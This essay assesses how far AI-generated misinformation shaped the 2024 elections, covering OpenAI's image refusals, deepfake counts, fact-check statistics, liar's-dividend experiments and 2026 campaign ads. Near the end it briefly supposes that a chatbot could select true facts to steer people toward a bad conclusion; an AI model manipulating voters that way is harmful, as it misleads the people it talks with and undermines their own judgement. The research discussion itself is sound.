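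After the election, OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had rejected over 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden or Tim Walz in the month before Election Day. That is more than 8,000 a day, which shows that OpenAI was enforcing its rule against pictures of candidates and that many people wanted such pictures.

The figure doesn't measure how much deception OpenAI prevented. It counts requests, not people, so someone who rephrased a prompt five times may account for five refusals. Many of the requests may have been for jokes. OpenAI did not say how many requests got past the filter, so the filter's success rate can't be calculated. Nobody knows how many of the people it refused then used another company's generator.

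OpenAI also said about one million ChatGPT responses had directed people to CanIVote.org in the same month, so it did carry out that promise on a large scale. It did not say what share of voting questions got a referral, or whether the rest of each answer was correct.

Frazier (2025), in *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections*, partly credits AI companies and public policy with protecting the 2024 elections. The companies' measures probably stopped some casual misuse, as the refused images suggest. But Frazier's larger claim is hard to test with what the companies disclosed, because the absence of an AI disaster could also mean that few people seriously tried to cause one.

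### After the accord

The commitments applied only "through 2024". The Munich Security Conference arranged a discussion among signatories in Rio de Janeiro that November and a round table in Munich in February 2025, but it mentions no renewed pledge from either. Just Security urged the companies to continue their efforts, fund safety teams steadily, publish enforcement figures and give independent researchers better access to data. The Brennan Center wanted signatories of any future accord to pay into a common fund for independent audits.

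OpenAI announced its own measures for the 2026 midterm elections. Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* reported that the company would provide live vote counts from the Associated Press and information on registration and voting from Democracy Works, the group behind TurboVote. These measures address the kind of error that Nelson had described, which the accord did not cover. OpenAI also offered its cybersecurity products to makers of American voting systems.

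The company again endorsed the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a bill that would ban deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates in political ads. It had first endorsed the bill in May 2024, and two years later Congress had not passed it.

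## How far AI misinformation shaped the 2024 vote

A fake usually has to go through four steps to affect an election: somebody makes it, it reaches voters, they believe it, and it changes their vote or keeps them at home. Researchers gathered plenty of evidence about the first two steps in 2024, but little about belief and almost none about voting.

### What people made

WIRED kept a database of known uses of AI in the year's elections worldwide. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the Princeton researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan analysed all 78 cases in the database and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his voice to read out messages he had typed. In 19 of the 22 cases where candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning, they seemed to want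 better campaign material rather than to mislead anyone.

Those 39 cases include chatbots' wrong answers about elections, so not all of them were harmless. Four of the other 39 were financial scams, so 35 were attempts to mislead people about politics.

Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated that making each deceptive item without AI, for instance by hiring a voice actor or a Photoshop expert, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. AI therefore saved little on any single fake, including the Biden robocall. The estimate is less convincing for the kind of campaign Kate Starbird had described to Fried, with a different message for each small audience, because a hundred versions at $300 each would cost $30,000 without AI.

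Another limit of the database is that it contains only cases that somebody noticed and identified as AI. The German Marshall Fund's list, which started in September 2023 and has 133 entries, has the same limit.

Foreign governments tried to use generative AI to influence the vote. The Russian operation Doppelganger used it to make social media advertisements for its websites, according to a report by the Atlantic Council (2024), a Washington think tank. OpenAI said in October that it had disrupted more than 20 operations that year that tried to use its models. It said it had "not seen evidence" of breakthroughs in their ability to "build viral audiences" (Tech Brew, 2024). OpenAI could judge only the operations it had caught, but American intelligence agencies had reached a similar view in September. They said generative AI was improving and speeding up parts of foreign influence operations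 but not revolutionising them.

### How many voters saw it

On 22 July 2024, nine days after a gunman tried to assassinate Donald Trump, Axios published an early assessment titled *The AI-generated disinformation dystopia that wasn't*. It said that most falsehoods that go viral during breaking news still come from real media in a false context, such as an old photograph with the wrong caption. Axios reporter Sara Fischer posted the article's opening sentence on X the next day, according to The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven't Destroyed Democracy—Yet*. This suggests, but does not confirm, that she wrote the article, and nothing connects it to Fried.

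Later counts support the article. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a review of the evidence on generative AI and elections, collects most of the figures below.

| Where | Sample | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's platforms worldwide | Misinformation rated by Meta's fact-checking partners | Under 1% |
| Logically Facts, a fact-checking organisation | 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |
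| Bangladesh | Items reviewed by fact-checkers | 1.9% |
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| United States | Election misinformation recorded by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |

The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the European Union and French elections combined.

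The News Literacy Project found cheapfakes, which are misleading media made without AI, seven times as often as AI content. One cheapfake slowed down Kamala Harris's speech so that she seemed to slur her words. In India, somebody cut the word "not" from a video of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict victory for his opponent, Narendra Modi. Michigan Public (2024) quoted an Indian creator, Sahid SK, who thought deepfakes were rare there only because "everybody's afraid of legal notices".

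These percentages don't measure how much of what voters saw was made with AI, because a fact-check counts an item once, however many people have seen it. Fact-checkers can also miss AI content that looks real. Meta's figure is lower than it would be for politics alone, because it compares AI content about elections, politics and social topics with all the misinformation that the fact-checkers rated. The Indian figure covers all viral messages, including true ones. Still, five counts with different methods all put AI's share in single digits, and they are unlikely to all be far off in the same direction.

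View counts can be misleading too. Brice (2024) reported on Election Day that most of the fake videos in one group on X showed tens of thousands of views, but these came mainly from bots and few from real people.

### Whether voters believed it

The July Axios article was reassuring partly because journalists had become quicker at exposing fakes. After the shooting, somebody altered a photograph to make the Secret Service agents around Trump appear to be smiling. Reuters, the Associated Press, the BBC and others soon debunked it, and ordinary tools such as reverse image search were enough. But the picture stayed on X with a correction attached.

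A correction may not undo all the damage. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) reports that deepfake videos influenced people who had been warned the videos were fake, including some who said they believed the warning. The experiments show that fast debunking is a weaker defence than the July article implied, but they do not measure how many voters a fake influenced in 2024.

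People also share things without believing them. The Atlantic Council observed that the public treated most deepfakes more like memes than credible evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that misinformation mostly succeeds with people who already agree with its message, who are less sceptical of it and may knowingly share a falsehood. In August, Trump shared images that falsely showed Taylor Swift and her fans supporting him. Some were AI-made, but two were real photographs of a Trump supporter who liked Swift. The images probably confirmed his followers' existing loyalty.

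Trump's campaign amplified the best-known falsehood of the election, that Haitian migrants in Ohio were stealing and eating pets. PolitiFact concluded that AI did not drive its spread. In an Axios survey reported by NDTV, voters worried more about lying politicians than about AI misinformation.

### Whether it changed votes

Simon and Altay cite Fried's July 2023 article as a source for the common claims that generative AI would increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality and make it more personal. They think all three claims exaggerate the risk to elections.

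On quantity, they reply that attention is scarce, so another thousand fakes mostly compete with the old ones for the same audience. On quality, they argue that a falsehood does not need to be sophisticated if it fits what its audience already thinks. On personalisation, they point out that most American campaign teams used AI for routine jobs such as drafting emails, and that many staff did not know how to do more.

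Their strongest evidence is that votes are hard to change by any means. An analysis of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, researchers showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, and the effects on turnout were detectable but small. It would be surprising if a few AI videos had a larger effect.

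This argument works best for fakes meant to persuade voters. It is weaker for messages that give the wrong voting day or tell people to stay home, because these can keep someone from voting without changing their opinion of a candidate. The Biden robocall was this kind of message, though Steve Kramer placed too few calls to change the winner.

Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, took a darker view of the campaign. Two days after the election, he described a contest "rife with organized efforts to sway voters". West (2024) named generative AI as a tool that made fake pictures, videos and stories easy to create and spread, but gave equal prominence to the public's very low confidence in journalists. West disagrees with Simon and Altay less than the difference in tone suggests. Disinformation can be widespread and harmful even if AI made only a small part of it,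 and organised efforts to sway voters are not evidence that votes changed.

Axios AI+ led with subjects other than misinformation immediately after the vote, covering what Trump's victory meant for AI regulation on 6 November and Elon Musk's role in cutting government on 7 November. Axios published a verdict on 3 December in *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024), but its author is unconfirmed, so the conclusion cannot be attributed to Fried.

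The article relied mainly on Nick Clegg of Meta, who said that any impact from AI on his company's services was "modest and limited in scope". Clegg was judging his own company's work, but the independent counts also showed that volumes were low. The article also made the useful point that the most troublesome deepfakes are those that powerful people share, whether or not they look real. A politician with millions of followers can easily put a deepfake in front of voters. The article mentioned Trump's Swift images and a video that Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, showed at a rally to link a rival to a militant group.

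None of this proves that AI had no effect. To measure an effect directly, researchers would need to know how the same people would have voted without the fakes, and nobody ran an experiment in 2024 to find out. Polls are too imprecise to answer the question. A deepfake that moved half a percentage point of voters could decide a close state, but a pollster would need to survey about 77,000 people before it and another 77,000 afterwards to distinguish that change from chance. Even then, the pollster would not know whether the deepfake had caused it.

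Simon and Altay argue that mass persuasion by AI would have left traces, such as unexplained gaps between polls and results, and that the evidence therefore rules out strong effects but not subtle ones. This is reasonable, although the Slovak election showed that such gaps can have other causes. Tech Brew's *What happened to the 'AI election'?* (2024) also found little clear evidence of an impact and quoted experts who cautioned that the full story was not yet known.

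### Doubt about true evidence

On 11 August 2024 Trump claimed that Harris had used AI to invent a crowd in photographs of her arrival at Detroit's airport. Many people had seen the crowd, and some had taken their own pictures. The story led the 13 August issue of AI+, which Fried presented. The item has no byline, and Scott Rosenberg and Megan Morrone are credited as editors, so its argument should be credited to Axios rather than to Fried.

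Axios' *Trump speeds AI-driven truth decay*, the website's version of the item, attributed its main claim to "many experts", who believed that AI's greatest danger is that its existence makes it easy to cast doubt on the truth, rather than the falsehoods it produces. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gets from dismissing true evidence as fake when everybody knows that fakes exist. Some defendants accused of attacking the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 had already tried this by arguing that photographs of them were AI fakes.

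Experiments have tested whether politicians benefit from falsely dismissing true stories about themselves as misinformation. The largest series, which began in February 2021, consists of five studies with 15,287 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real, embarrassing statement by one of four politicians who were no longer active. In the main comparison, some then saw a response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation, while others saw no response.

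Among participants who had read about the scandal, the lie raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations if the politician suggested that nobody can tell what is true any more, and by 0.21 if the politician blamed opponents. In the first study, the share of people who would not support the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Among participants who had watched video of the scandal, three of the four tests showed no significant gain. The fourth, from November 2022, showed a gain of 0.14 standard deviations when the politician blamed opponents.

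These results support the general idea more strongly than a special role for AI. A politician can call a written story fake news without deepfakes, and politicians did so long before ChatGPT. AI should help politicians most when they dismiss a video, but the evidence was weakest for video.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, got a different result for video. In early 2024 they showed a German sample of 182 people real footage of one of two American state politicians slurring through a speech. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale and were more inclined to think the video had been manipulated.

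That is a large difference, but the study had no group that saw no response. An apology confirms that the politician did something wrong, so some of the difference may come from the damage done by apologising. Belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the difference. The participants were mostly students, and they judged foreign politicians they had little reason to feel strongly about. American voters would know much more about a presidential candidate.

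Neither project found that a false claim of fakery generally reduced people's trust in the media. That counts against the idea that one such lie could lead to the "world in which nobody trusts anything" in the item's warning, but hearing such claims for years might have a different effect.

Trump's claim about Detroit differs somewhat from the experiments because he was attacking evidence that helped his opponent rather than trying to escape a scandal of his own. Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, was a closer match because he blamed AI for a damaging report about himself. An expert told a local television station that what Robinson described would be "nearly impossible". Robinson lost, though nobody can say how he would have done without blaming AI.

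The Axios item also acknowledged that warnings about deepfakes make it easier for people to question any evidence they dislike. Simon and Altay similarly argue that alarming stories about AI and elections may reduce confidence in democracy. News organisations that reported the danger, including Axios, could therefore have added to it slightly.

### Whether the verdict still holds in 2026

Some of the conditions that limited AI's effect in 2024 have changed. The December 2024 Axios article said generated images were still imprecise enough for experts to debunk, "at least for now". In April, The American Prospect (2026) reported that the fakes of 2024 had been easier to spot, with signs such as extra fingers. Campaign staff also feared a backlash if they used AI, openly or secretly. Researchers who searched Meta's and Google's advertising archives after the 2024 general election found no widespread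 use of AI to deceive voters.

By September 2026, AI-generated campaign advertisements were "flooding the airwaves and social media", according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026). Kapoor and Narayanan had identified distribution as the main obstacle for AI misinformation. Generative AI lowers the cost of producing a fake but not of spreading it. But a campaign that already buys television time doesn't face this obstacle and can show a fabricated scene to people who would never have searched for one.

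The field experiments on advertising still suggest that most of these ads will change few votes, but the experiments tested ordinary campaign material, not invented footage of an opponent. Axios published its report before the midterms on 3 November, so it is evidence of how campaigns used AI, not of how the ads affected the result.

Doubt about real evidence may also be growing. Nate Persily of Stanford told Axios that Americans were losing faith in elite institutions to tell them what is true, and that AI made this worse. Poynter, an American journalism institute, gave the example of a photograph of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro on Truth Social. Even without anyone calling it fake, the picture was hard to believe because earlier posts had contained AI-altered images.

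Chatbots could influence voters more than advertisements do. Axios warned in its July 2024 article that chatbots' individual answers about breaking news were much harder to police than deepfakes. Simon and Altay report growing evidence that talking with a chatbot can significantly change people's opinions, for instance by reducing belief in conspiracy theories or worries about a vaccine. In research from 2025, AI could be as persuasive per person as humans, but only under ideal conditions in which people had to see the messages. Traditional campaigning was still much easier to expand.

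Early evidence also suggested that chatbots persuade mainly by giving facts and answering each person's objections. The chatbot that reduced belief in false conspiracy theories did not reduce belief in a true one, the CIA's secret MK Ultra programme. That is encouraging, but a chatbot can also select true facts to support a bad conclusion. Participants were paid, so the experiments do not show how many voters would choose to argue about politics with a chatbot.

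Simon and Altay wrote in July 2025, when only 7% of people surveyed in 46 markets used generative AI for news. Their argument that AI misinformation has small effects depends heavily on how hard it is to reach voters. It weakens as more people ask chatbots political questions, because anyone who influences the answers already has an audience.
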